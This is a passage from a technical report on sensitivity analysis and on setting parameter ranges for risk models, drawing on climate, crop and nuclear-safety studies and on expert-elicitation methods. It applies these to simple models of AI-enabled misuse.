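Climate sensitivity also passed a stricter test. Borgonovo and colleagues call an input robustly the most important if its lowest first-order index across the distributions is higher than every other input's highest. An input could rank first all 19 times and still fail, because the test can compare indices from different distributions.

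This is good evidence that the top rank in DICE survives moderate changes in the widths. But scaling all eight standard deviations together could hardly have changed the ranking, because the inputs in DICE act almost separately. The other 16 alternatives changed one width at a time, so none combined a narrower distribution for climate sensitivity with a wider one for the input ranked closest to it. None moved the centre of a distribution either. Borgonovo and colleagues mention that scientists had published 19 different distributions for climate sensitivity within ten years, but these are not the 19 sets in their test.

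### What decides whether a ranking holds

Much of the difference between WARM and DICE comes from how far the top-ranked input was ahead of the others. If the temperature in 2100 responds roughly linearly to climate sensitivity, halving the standard deviation of climate sensitivity cuts its contribution to the variance to a quarter. Climate sensitivity still ranked first, so its original contribution must have been at least about four times that of any other input. The second- and third-ranked inputs were closer together, and their order changed in 3 of the 19 cases.

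The three-factor example barely fails the same test. Halving the range for attempts on the logarithmic scale, from a ratio of 100 to a ratio of 10, produced an exact tie between attempts and success.

The assessor can also run a version of Paleari and Confalonieri's analysis on this example. Suppose the assessor is unsure how wide the ranges should be, so the ratio of the upper end to the lower end could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 for attempts and from 3.2 to 32 for success, with all values equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Success then outranks attempts in about 6% of cases. If the assessor is 50% more uncertain, so that the ratios run from 3.2 to 3,200 and from 1.8 to 56, the figure rises to about 17%. How often the ranking reverses therefore depends on the ranges assumed for the widths. The same applies to the 22% for WARM, although there the published measurements limited what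 Paleari and Confalonieri could assume.

Rankings are also more sensitive to the assumed ranges when inputs interact or have nonlinear effects. Paleari and Confalonieri found that their results depended mainly on the distributions of parameters with one or both of these properties. When inputs interact, a mistake about one range can affect more than one rank. DICE has few interactions. Its first-order indices add up to between 0.92 and 0.96 under all 19 sets of distributions, so interactions account for at most 8% of the variance.

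A ranking can change even when parameters don't interact, because two inputs with similar contributions can easily swap places. *Sensitivity analysis of the rice model WARM in Europe* (Confalonieri, Bellocchi and colleagues, 2010) found only limited interactions among the most relevant parameters, yet the top two swapped in 22% of Paleari and Confalonieri's cases.

The input that contributes most to the result may not be the one whose range most needs checking. *New statistical methodology for second level global sensitivity analysis* (2019) illustrates this with a simulated accident in a sodium-cooled nuclear reactor, in which the coolant pumps stop and the reactor fails to shut down. Three inputs largely determine the course of the accident. The analysts fixed the general form of each input's distribution, treated one of its parameters as uncertain, and drew 200 combinations of distributions.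 The second input ranked as the most influential in all 200. But uncertainty about the first input's distribution had the greatest effect on the sensitivity results as a whole, so the analysts recommended investigating that distribution before the others.

Conditions that the analyst holds fixed can also change a ranking. In *Impact of input forcings variability on the global sensitivity analysis*, Radišić, Lauvernet and Vidard (2024) studied six soil parameters in PESHMELBA, a model of water in farmland. They kept the parameters' distributions the same but repeated the analysis with different rainfall records, and the rankings changed. To get a single ranking, they averaged the sensitivity indices over the rainfall records, giving more weight to those under which the output varied more. Someone using this method must decide which rainfall the model should cover, much as someone doing an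 ordinary analysis must decide the ranges.

### The cost of checking

Analysts don't always repeat a sensitivity analysis, because it can take a lot of computing. *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators* (Meynaoui, Marrel and Laurent, 2022), a later version of the reactor study, describes the obvious procedure as a double loop, in which the computer draws a set of distributions, runs a complete sensitivity analysis with it, and starts again with another set. Sobol' indices can require tens of thousands of runs per analysis, and a reactor simulation is slow. Even for DICE, 10,000 runs took about 12 hours on a desktop computer, so 19 full analyses would have taken more than nine days. Borgonovo and colleagues ran DICE itself only for the original distributions and used a fast statistical approximation of it for the other 18.

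Another solution is to reuse the original runs. If a new distribution makes some input values twice as likely as the old one did, the analyst gives runs with those values twice the weight. Borgonovo and colleagues demonstrate this on a standard test formula with three inputs. From 10,000 runs with uniform distributions, the second input has a first-order index of 0.45. Reweighting those runs to represent bell curves raises the index to 0.83. The second input ranks first either way, so the ranks alone don't show that its index almost doubled.

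Reweighting can only use values from the original runs, so it cannot reveal a step outside the original range. An analyst who plans to reweight should therefore start with ranges wider than anyone prefers and narrow them afterwards.

### Ten teams and one reactor accident

In an international nuclear safety exercise, different analysts chose the ranges for the same problem. The exercise, the OECD's BEMUSE programme, ran from 2004 to 2010 and covered accidents in which a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water. In the first part, teams simulated an experiment that had already taken place at LOFT, a test facility with a real nuclear core. *The BEMUSE Programme*, an account of this part, reports that the teams differed both in which inputs they treated as uncertain and in the ranges they gave them.

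*Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011) compares the results of ten teams. One output was the second peak in the temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. The uncertainty bands for this peak ranged from 127 to 599 kelvin wide. Their upper ends, which analysts compare with the regulatory limit, differed by up to 200 kelvin.

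The teams could check their bands against the LOFT measurements. One team's band for the second temperature peak fell below the measured value because its central estimate was too low and it had allowed very little uncertainty above that estimate. Four of the ten teams had too low an upper bound for the time at which the emergency water tanks began to discharge. Each upper bound was supposed to cover at least 95% of possible results, so misses should have been rare. Four misses suggest that some teams were overconfident, although the errors may have had a common cause, since several teams used the same computer codes.

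The organisers responded by standardising the ranges. For the second part, a simulated accident at the Zion nuclear power plant in the United States, three of the teams drew up a list of common inputs with a range and a distribution for each. The initial power of the core, for example, could vary by 2% either way, and the pressure in the containment building by 15%. The organisers strongly recommended the list, but not everyone used all of it.

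Considerable differences remained. The 14 uncertainty bands for the maximum cladding temperature had only 17 kelvin in common, from 1,221 to 1,238. Glaeser and colleagues explain that the central estimates already differed by up to 141 kelvin, and that three teams had considered uncertainty only in the common inputs, not in the equations in their codes. So some of the disagreement over LOFT probably came from the codes and the people who used them, not just from the ranges.

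BEMUSE was a comparison exercise, and no licence depended on it. But *BEMUSE Phase V Report Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis of a LBLOCA* (D'Auria, 2009) reports that countries including the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil use methods of this kind directly in licensing. If a plant's true margin were smaller than the 200 kelvin that separated the teams' upper bounds, one team could find that the plant met the limit and another that it didn't. Glaeser and colleagues describe no such case, and the studies of WARM, DICE and the sodium-cooled reactor concern rankings rather than decisions.

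### Applying the results to models of AI misuse

None of these studies tested a model of AI misuse, so their figures don't apply to such models. The 22% for WARM depends on what researchers had published about rice and on how close its top two parameters were. DICE's stability depends on climate sensitivity ranking far ahead of the other parameters.

The same mechanism applies to a simple misuse model, which may be more exposed to it than DICE or WARM. In DICE and WARM, the equations of physics, biology or economics give some inputs more influence than others before anyone chooses a range. A model that only multiplies actors, attempts, success and damage has no such built-in differences. Its ranking of parameters may still be robust if one is far more uncertain than the rest, but the assessor has to show that the difference in uncertainty is real.

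This is harder to show for AI than for rice. Newman and colleagues found too little suitable literature to resample for three simulators of rivers and crops, and nobody has published repeated measurements of how many people would attempt an attack with an AI system's help. If the ranges come from experts, an assessor could leave out one expert at a time instead of one paper. This would show whether the ranking depends on a single person's judgement, but it would not detect a mistake that all the experts share. The BEMUSE teams could find their mistakes by comparing their bands with a measured temperature, but there is no equivalent measurement for an attack that has never happened.

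A reactor simulation may be too slow to repeat under 200 sets of distributions, but a computer can run a simple misuse model, which multiplies four numbers, millions of times in a few seconds. Computing time therefore does not prevent an assessor from publishing the model's ranking of parameters under several defensible sets of ranges, including one that halves the width of the top-ranked parameter's range and widens the second-ranked parameter's.

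## Setting ranges from data, physical limits and past cases

An assessor who plans to publish a ranking under several defensible sets of ranges must first decide which ranges are defensible. Experts can supply ranges, but the assessor can often also set a range, or at least one end of it, from measurements, physical limits, published values or records of past events. In doing so, the assessor assumes that the evidence resembles the case being assessed, and a reader who sees only the finished range can't tell how closely the two match.

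### Measurements

Suppose 20 volunteers try a laboratory task that stands in for one step of an attack, and two succeed. The observed success rate is 10%, and the 90% confidence interval runs from about 1.8% to 28%. Two or more successes would happen only 5% of the time if the true rate were 1.8%, as would two or fewer if it were 28%. With 20 successes among 200 volunteers, the interval would narrow to about 7% to 14%.

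A 90% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in at least 90% of repeated experiments. It differs from a 90% credible interval, which expresses a 90% belief that the true value lies in that particular range. Assessors often use the two interchangeably, which does little harm if they have plenty of data or knew little about the parameter beforehand.

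The interval also covers only sampling error. If the volunteers are students and the attackers would be trained technicians, testing 200 students instead of 20 narrows the range without bringing it closer to the technicians' success rate. An assessor can widen the range to allow for the difference, but how much to widen it is a judgement.

### Physical and logical limits

Some values are impossible. A probability can't exceed 100%, and if one attempt takes a team six months of full-time work, the team can make at most two a year. Such limits help catch impossible draws in a simulation.

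Physical limits are usually too wide to use as plausible ranges. The number of capable actors is certainly between zero and the population of the world, but an assessor who treated every value in between as equally likely would be assuming an average of about four billion. Some apparent limits also depend on technology. For example, a limit of two attempts a year no longer holds if software does part of the work or lets the team run several attempts at once.

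### Published values

Another common method is to collect published estimates and use the lowest and highest as the range. The true value falls outside this range only if all the estimates are too high or all are too low. If the estimates are independent, and each is equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of this is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ for n estimates. The range is therefore roughly a 94% interval for five estimates, a 75% interval for three, and a 50% interval for two.

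The papers may not be independent, however. If five papers all took their figures from the same two measurements, the range is still only a 50% interval. An assessor can check for this by tracing each figure to its original source. Like the jackknife, tracing won't reveal a bias that all the original measurements share.

### Events that have happened rarely or never

Many parameters of a misuse model concern events with hardly any history. Suppose n independent trials have produced no events. If each trial has a probability p of producing one, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

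(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so np is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0, and the upper limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without an event, the limit is about 3%. With ten trials, the rule gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%.

By the same reasoning, if nothing has happened in T years, the upper limit is about 3/T events a year. If reliable records showed no attempts in 50 years by the 20,000 actors in the three-factor example, the upper limit would be 0.06 attempts a year, or 3 in a million per actor. This is well below the 10 in a million the assessor assumed, so the records would justify a narrower range.

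A record that includes only successful attacks is much less informative. Fifty years without one puts an upper limit of 6% a year on the incident rate, which is looser than the 2.9% the simulation already gave. An assessor relying only on such a record would need 1,500 years without a successful attack to show that the rate is below 0.2% a year.

If a few events have occurred, the Poisson distribution gives an interval for the expected number over the same period. This assumes that events are independent, their rate is constant and the record is complete.

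| Events recorded | 90% interval for the expected number | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.0 | – |
| 1 | 0.05 to 4.7 | 92 |
| 2 | 0.36 to 6.3 | 18 |
| 5 | 2.0 to 10.5 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 5.4 to 17.0 | 3.1 |

Dividing these numbers by the length of the period gives rates. One event in 20 years is compatible with about 0.003 to 0.24 events a year, and two events with about 0.018 to 0.31. If only half of all events are recorded, both ends of each range double.

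An empty record also makes simulation harder, because the data put no lower limit on the rate except zero. A Bayesian analysis supplies one by starting from a prior distribution, which describes the assessor's beliefs before seeing the data. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives a 90% credible interval from 0.05/T to 3.0/T. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that gives more weight to low rates, gives an interval from 0.002/T to 1.9/T. The upper ends are similar, but the lower ends differ by a factor of 26, and the variance of the logarithm of the rate is three times as large under the Jeffreys prior. In a model that multiplies its parameters, the choice of prior could therefore move this parameter to the top of the ranking, and an empty record contains no evidence about which prior is better.

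### Choosing the period and the reference class

The Poisson interval takes the count of events as given, but the choice of what to count often changes the result more than the statistical uncertainty does. For example, one person in Japan was responsible for ten of the National Academies' 13 radiological events.

| What the assessor counts | Number | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every event in the database | 13 | 7.7 to 20.7 |
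| The ten in Japan as a single campaign | 4 | 1.4 to 9.2 |
| Only the events outside Japan | 3 | 0.8 to 7.8 |

The count of 4 is far below the lower end of the interval calculated from 13. The interval in the top row is also too narrow, because ten envelopes that one person posts within three days are not independent events. An estimate of how many people attempt radiological attacks should probably count the campaign once, but someone planning how many contaminated envelopes a mail room must handle might count all ten.

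The choice of period matters in the same way. Suppose a register lists 12 incidents in 40 years, nine of them in the last five. The full record gives 0.3 a year, with a 90% interval from 0.17 to 0.49. The last five years give 1.8 a year, with an interval from 0.94 to 3.1. The intervals don't overlap. Each spans a factor of about three, but the choice of period changes the estimate by a factor of six. An assessor who uses all 40 years assumes that the rise is chance or temporary, while one who uses the last five assumes that it will last. Choosing those five years because the incidents cluster there biases the estimate upwards.

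When there are only one or two events, the statistical interval may still matter more than the choice of period, since it can span a factor of 92 for one event or 18 for two. When there are no events, the upper limit depends entirely on the period. A hundred years without a particular kind of attack gives a limit of 3% a year. If the assessor counts only the three years since a certain tool became available, the limit is one attack a year.

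There is no formula for choosing the right class. A broad class usually contains more events and gives a narrower interval, but its events resemble the case less. An assessor can at least repeat the calculation for every class they would defend, then use the lowest and highest ends of the resulting intervals as the range. For the register, this range is 0.17 to 3.1 incidents a year, a factor of 18, and it describes what the assessor knows more fairly than either interval alone.

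### Working backwards from outputs

When analysts can't measure a parameter directly, they can sometimes measure its effects instead. *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes inverse uncertainty quantification methods, which infer the uncertainty of a model's inputs by comparing its outputs with experiments. *How to quantify uncertainties in thermal-hydraulic simulations for nuclear safety* (Ghione, Sargentini and Damblin, 2025) explains that analysts usually attach a multiplier to an uncertain equation in the model, where a multiplier of 1 leaves the equation unchanged. They then look for the range of multipliers that would account for the gaps between calculation and measurement.

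Wu and colleagues divide the methods into three families. Frequentist methods search for the values, or for the mean and variance of a distribution, that make the measurements most likely. Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution and update it with the measurements. In empirical methods, the analyst guesses a range, runs the model with values drawn from it, and adjusts the range until the results cover enough of the measurements.

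Ordinary calibration, by contrast, aims to bring the model closer to the data. A model that already fits needs no calibration, but its inputs may still be uncertain, because many combinations of inputs can fit equally well. The three-factor example is an extreme case. If an assessor knew that incidents occur at a rate of 0.2% a year, 20,000 actors making one attempt per million actors a year would fit, and so would 2,000 actors making ten per million, given the same success rate. The data determine only the product of the three factors, so a higher number of actors requires a lower rate of attempts or of success. A simulation that drew the three independently would include combinations that the data had ruled out.

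### The PREMIUM benchmark

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Post-BEMUSE Reflood Model Input Uncertainty Methods (PREMIUM) Benchmark* (2017) reports on an exercise on inverse methods, which the agency organised after teams in BEMUSE had given the same inputs different ranges. Sixteen organisations studied reflood, the stage of an accident when emergency water rises around overheated fuel rods. They used measurements from FEBA, a German test facility, to set ranges for the influential parameters in their codes, usually two to six parameters. They then tested those ranges on PERICLES, a French facility, without first seeing its measurements.

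Two French organisations, the atomic energy commission CEA and the nuclear safety institute IRSN, used the same version of the same code, CATHARE, and set ranges for the same two equations. They used different inverse methods. These are their ranges for the multipliers:

| Parameter | CEA | IRSN |
|---|---|---|
| Heat transfer from dry fuel rods | 0.73 to 1.44 | 0.58 to 1.56 |
| Friction between steam and droplets | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.1 to 7.3 |

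CEA's and IRSN's ranges for heat transfer roughly agree. For friction, the upper end of CEA's range is 1.05 times the lower end, while the upper end of IRSN's is 73 times the lower end. The Nuclear Energy Agency attributes the difference mainly to the methods' assumptions about how parameters depend on one another. If a result were simply the product of the heat transfer and friction multipliers, friction would account for about 0.6% of the variance of its logarithm with CEA's ranges and 95% with IRSN's. A reactor code is more complicated than that, so the actual shares would differ, but two competent teams using the same experiments could have reached opposite conclusions about which equation to study.

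The results depended more on the method than on the code, but choices made in applying the method also affected them. Bel V, a Belgian organisation, used CEA's method, CIRCÉ, and the same version of CATHARE as CEA, but obtained significantly different results, partly because it had modelled the facility differently and chosen different parameters.

To check the ranges, most teams ran their codes 200 times with inputs drawn from those ranges. They took the 5th and 195th results as the ends of a band that should have contained about 95% of the measurements. For FEBA, the experiment used to set the ranges, the bands contained 83% on average. For PERICLES, which provided new data, they contained 65% on average, and between 37% and 87% for individual quantities. The ranges were too narrow or in the wrong place, even for the data they were based on.

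Both facilities simulated reflood, but FEBA had a single bundle of rods and PERICLES had three, with water and steam flowing between the bundles. FEBA also started with hotter rods and injected colder water. So a range derived under one set of conditions failed under another, even though the two differed much less than a laboratory exercise differs from a real attack.

All six contributions whose bands contained the main measurements from both experiments had bands that the organisers classed as wide or very wide. But width alone was not enough. The German organisation GRS had very wide bands on PERICLES that still missed measurements because its central calculation was poor.

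Some teams had shifted the centre of each range to fit FEBA better, which sometimes worsened their results on PERICLES. The shifts also produced a few ranges narrower than the instruments' accuracy, which the Nuclear Energy Agency considers physically unrealistic. When CEA repeated its analysis without shifting the centres, its bands became slightly wider and its results on PERICLES were much better. The agency recommends against such shifts.

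It also concludes that a range found in this way is valid only with the full set of parameters that the analyst quantified together. If an important parameter is missing from the set, the ranges for the others will also reflect its uncertainty. Copying a published range from one model into another is therefore a problem. For example, if an analyst inferred a success rate from past incidents while assuming 20,000 capable actors, that rate is wrong for a model that assumes 2,000.

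### Which experiments to use

A successor project, ATRIUM, began in December 2021. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *ATRIUM Project spotlights best practices in nuclear thermal-hydraulics uncertainty quantification*, the project's members held their final meeting in November 2025 and were still preparing the final report. Ghione and colleagues at CEA describe a first exercise on how fast water and steam escape through a break. They report that only hierarchical methods produced bands containing at least 95% of the measurements.

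A non-hierarchical method assumes that a multiplier has one true value in every experiment, so more data shrink its range towards a point. A hierarchical method lets the value differ between experiments and estimates by how much. CEA's hierarchical analysis gave 95% ranges of 0.53 to 3.72 for one multiplier and 0.50 to 1.93 for another, and the resulting bands missed only 3 of 275 measurements. This is encouraging, but CEA was reporting on its own method and had not yet published the full comparison. A hierarchical structure also doesn't guarantee a good range, since CIRCÉ is hierarchical and its users had some of the narrowest and least successful bands in PREMIUM.

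The ATRIUM teams had hundreds of measurements available but still had a version of the reference-class problem. In the first exercise, almost every team used a different list of experiments. In the second, which concerned heat transfer from very hot surfaces, four organisations rated one set of experiments the least representative of a reactor accident, while three rated it the most representative.

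### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance asks assessors to explain their ranges but doesn't prescribe them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects analysts to consider uncertainty both in their calculations and in interpreting the findings, in its guidance on probabilistic risk assessment, *Treatment of uncertainties associated with PRAs in risk-informed decision making (NUREG1855)*. The current version, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), separates uncertainty about parameters from uncertainty about the model and about what the model leaves out. Analysts should record the assumptions they made where experts have no agreed approach, and check whether a reasonable alternative would change the comparison with the regulator's guidelines.

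Under EFSA's uncertainty guidance, assessors should define each quantity precisely enough that someone could in principle measure it. They should then look for sources of uncertainty in every part of the assessment, quantify the combined effect as far as they can, and describe separately any uncertainty they cannot quantify.

To support the upper limit of 6% a year from a record with no incidents, an assessor following this advice would write down what counts as an incident, why the record starts 50 years ago, how likely an incident was to go unrecorded, and why the coming years should resemble the past. The chance that they won't may be impossible to quantify, in which case the assessor should tell the reader that the 6% doesn't include it.

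### Best-estimate and conservative ranges

A best-estimate range covers where the assessor believes the true value lies. A conservative range is deliberately shifted towards more dangerous values, for example by using only the high end of a success rate. Nuclear engineers originally relied on conservative analysis, which Wu and colleagues describe as deliberately combining pessimistic and even unphysical assumptions. This produced large safety margins, but it also made the simulations inaccurate and nuclear power more expensive. The United States began to accept realistic accident analyses in 1988, if analysts also quantified the uncertainty.

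Conservative values can be useful for screening. If a system meets the limit even when every input is at its worst plausible value, the assessor may not need to refine the inputs. If it doesn't meet the limit, the result is hard to interpret because the pessimism compounds across inputs. In the three-factor example, multiplying the high ends gives 12.6% a year, which only about one simulation run in 190 exceeds, so that estimate is much more conservative than any single input. With ten equally uncertain parameters, only about one run in ten million would exceed the equivalent product. An assessor who wants a cautious answer can instead keep best-estimate ranges for the inputs and compare a high percentile of the result with the limit, which makes the degree of caution explicit.

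It isn't always clear whether a higher or lower value is more cautious. Suppose an assessor thinks attackers would succeed 4% of the time without an AI system and 10% of the time with it. Raising the 4% to 8% to be safe increases the estimate of existing risk, but it also cuts the estimated uplift from six percentage points to two, which makes the AI system look safer.

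## Setting ranges by asking experts

When measurements, physical limits and past cases don't determine a range, the assessor has to ask experts. The width of the final range then depends partly on how the assessor asks the questions, how well the experts judge the limits of their own knowledge, and how the assessor combines their answers, even though the 5th and 95th percentiles they give can look as precise as a measurement.

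### From a question to a range

The assessor starts by writing a question that every expert will read in the same way. "How likely are attackers to succeed?" could refer to one attempt or a whole campaign, and to any AI system or a particular one. In the study *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the group discussed the wording and revised several questions before each expert gave the facilitator confidential lowest, highest and best estimates.

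Assessors disagree about how much a single question should cover. Experts tend to find narrow questions easier, and their answers show an assessor more exactly where they disagree. But someone then has to combine those answers in a model, and the experts may not believe the model. For example, if an attack is profitable, more people may try it, and defenders who lose money may improve their defences. An expert who estimates total yearly damage can allow for both effects, which separate questions about attempts and success may miss. If the experts have enough time, an assessor can ask both kinds of question and investigate any large difference between the results.

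The order in which experts give the numbers also matters. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes a common sequence. The expert first gives the lowest and highest values that seem possible, then the median, and then the lower and upper quartiles, which have a quarter of the probability below and above them, respectively. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence and anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting number. An expert who gives a best guess first may set the range by going only a little above and below it.

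The facilitator then fits a distribution to the answers and shows the expert what it implies. Suppose an expert gives 10% as the median for an attack's probability of success, with quartiles of 6% and 16%. A lognormal curve fitted to these answers has a 90% range of roughly 3% to 33%. If the expert thinks 33% is far too high, they need to change one of their earlier answers. In a study of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease, Williams and colleagues turned each expert's medians into a picture of 100 imaginary patients, coloured by test result. Experts who found the picture implausible could revise their numbers.

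### Four protocols

Published protocols arrange these steps differently, mainly in how much the experts talk to one another and who produces the final range.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | Source of the final range |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Judge alone, then discuss | The group agrees on one distribution |
| Cooke's classical model | No discussion of answers needed | Average weighted by scores on test questions |
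| IDEA | Judge alone, discuss, judge alone again | Average of the second-round answers |
| Delphi | Anonymous rounds, often without meeting | Summary of the last round |

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first declare their interests and the evidence they will rely on. Each expert then gives a probability distribution for the parameter. After seeing one another's distributions, they discuss the differences and try to agree on one. If they can't, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This lets an expert accept a group distribution without giving up a personal opinion.

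In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts usually give a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. The assessor then rescales the ranges to the same level of confidence. If someone is 60% sure that a rate lies between 2% and 10%, with a best guess of 5%, the usual way to get a 90% range is to multiply the distances from the best guess by 90/60, which gives 0.5% to 12.5%. This scaling relies on an assumption about the shape of the expert's uncertainty. SaferAI used IDEA for its models of cyberattacks.

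Delphi, which dates from the 1950s, is the oldest of the four. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may revise their own. Anonymity stops a senior person from dominating but makes misunderstandings harder to find. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of obstetric fistula, criticises Delphi and committees for forcing experts to agree. The criticism is fair if the assessor reports only the consensus, but also reporting the spread of the final answers preserves some of the disagreement.

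Cooke's classical model is the only one of the four with a built-in test of the experts. Along with the real questions, the experts answer seed questions, whose answers the assessor knows but they don't. For each one, they usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would depart from those proportions by chance at least as far as this expert did.

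The assessor multiplies this score by an information score, which rewards narrow distributions, to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. A narrow distribution can't easily make up for poor calibration, because the information score changes slowly as distributions narrow. According to *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which describes a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, a factor of two between experts' information scores is already very noticeable. Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands.

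### How well experts' ranges match the truth

Seed questions also provide evidence about how well calibrated experts generally are. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) analysed 45 published studies with 453 experts, who each answered 7 to 21 seed questions. Of these experts, 75% had calibration scores below 0.05. If all the experts had been well calibrated and the questions independent, only about 5% would be expected to score that low.

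An expert's score depends on where the true values fall relative to both the ranges and the medians, so these scores don't mean that 75% of the ranges missed. The median number of seed questions in these studies was ten. If an expert answers ten questions and the misses are split as evenly as possible above and below the ranges, four misses give a score of about 0.10 and five give about 0.01. In that case, the score falls below 0.05 only if at least half of the expert's 90% ranges miss. But an expert whose ranges contain all ten true values can still score about 0.001 if those values all lie above the medians. The low scores in the 45 studies show that most experts' distributions were too narrow, in the wrong place, or both.

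Calleo's simulations show more clearly how narrow ranges lead to misses. The last column below gives the share of simulated experts who scored below 0.05 on 30 independent questions. The middle column follows from the simulation's assumption that errors are bell-shaped.

| Width of the stated 90% range, compared with the correct width | True values inside the range | Experts scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
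| 100% | 90% | 4% |
| 80% | 81% | 23% |
| 65% | 71% | 65% |
| 50% | 59% | 96% |

If an expert's ranges are a fifth too narrow, the true value falls outside them nearly twice as often as intended, but an assessor would usually fail to detect this with 30 questions. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. With the usual ten seed questions, an assessor can identify a badly overconfident expert but cannot rank several moderately overconfident ones.

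Facilitators try to reduce overconfidence through training. SHELF recommends a practice problem before the real questions, and practice questions with known answers can give experts feedback. A well-calibrated person's 90% ranges would be expected to miss two true values out of 20 and would miss five or more only about 4% of the time, so someone who misses six has good reason to widen their ranges. Williams and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, so their results can't show how much training helps. Practice on general questions may also do little to improve estimates about attackers, where experts rarely learn the right answer.

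### What performance weighting gains

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke and Goossens compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 45 studies. Cooke's weights did better in 44, and in 27 they beat both equal weights and the single best expert. These results are weaker evidence for Cooke's weights than they seem, because Cooke and Goossens measured success by the same product of calibration and information that sets the weights, and they used the same seed questions for both. An expert who was lucky on those questions would get a high weight and then improve the combined result on the same questions.

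An out-of-sample test avoids this by setting the weights on some seed questions and scoring the result on others. Eggstaff and colleagues did so for 62 studies, splitting each study's questions into two groups in every possible way. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, by researchers who had used Cooke's method to estimate sea-level rise, presents the results as clear support for the method. This test is much fairer than the first, but it still measured success with Cooke's combined score. Other comparisons were less favourable. According to Williams and colleagues' summary, Clemen found in 2008 that Cooke's weights gave narrower but less well-calibrated distributions than equal weights, and Lin and Cheng found in 2009 that the two performed about equally well.

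Williams and colleagues ran a small out-of-sample test. Three neurology specialists answered ten seed questions alone, then discussed them under SHELF. The researchers scored Cooke's method on each question using weights set from the other nine.

| Expert or method | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2,939.8 | 48.5 |
| Expert 2 | 26.9 | 45.9 |
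| Expert 3 | 24.7 | 40.2 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 |
| Cooke's weights | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 |

All three ways of combining the experts' judgments beat every individual expert on the logarithmic score, which is higher when a distribution puts more density on the true value. The differences between the methods are small, and three experts are too few to show which is best. SHELF also had an advantage because the experts were considering each question for the second time.

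The case also shows that the choice of seed questions can greatly change an expert's weight. Cooke's method gave the first expert no weight, mainly because of four questions that asked for a number of people out of 100,000 instead of a percentage. Without those questions, the expert would have had the largest weight, 0.45. The expert's views moved closer to the others' in the group discussion, so the expert may have had trouble with the scale rather than lacked knowledge.

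Calleo raises a different problem, which is that seed questions are often related. Suppose experts estimate the number of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, and violence rises unexpectedly everywhere. A well-calibrated expert could underestimate most of the eight numbers because of that one surprise, but the usual score treats the errors as independent. In Calleo's simulations with related questions, up to 68% of well-calibrated experts scored below 0.05. In three published studies on political violence, conflict and the oil market, the 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although these figures depend on how Calleo modelled the relationships.

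Correcting for this would not make most experts look well calibrated. Even if every set of questions contained only half as much information as its length suggests, 52.5% of the 453 experts would still score below 0.05. But under the same assumption, the correction would move more than 5% of the total weight between experts in 44% of the studies. The weights are often very concentrated even before the correction. In the political violence study, all 15 experts scored below 0.001, and the optimised method gave 98.2% of the weight to one of them. Readers of a summary that mentioned only "15 experts" would not know that one expert largely determined the range.

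In another simulation, Calleo weighted eight experts by their scores on 20 seed questions and tested the result on 40 new ones. Weighting the experts in proportion to their scores made their combined quantiles 13% to 19% better than weighting them equally. When the assessor also chose the cut-off that maximised the score on the seed questions, the result ranged from about 6% better to 1% worse. This suggests that the scores contain useful information, but fitting the weights too closely to a few questions wastes much of it. The size of the gain depends on the faults Calleo gave the simulated experts.

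### Combining ranges that barely overlap

An assessor who weights the experts equally must still decide what to average. Suppose that, in the three-factor example, three experts estimate the number of attempts per million capable actors per year. Each gives a lognormal distribution whose 90% range spans a factor of ten, but the ranges barely overlap.

| Estimate | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Upper end ÷ lower end |
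|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 10 |
| Expert B | 0.32 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Expert C | 2.5 | 7.9 | 25 | 10 |
| Median of the percentiles | 0.32 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Average of the distributions | 0.06 | 1.0 | 16 | about 270 |

For the fourth row, the assessor takes the middle value in each column. The result is B's range, and it would be the same if C's numbers were a thousand times as high. For the last row, the assessor averages the three experts' probabilities for each possible value, which is the same as picking an expert at random and drawing from that expert's distribution. C's distribution accounts for a third of the total probability in this average and nearly all of the top 5%.

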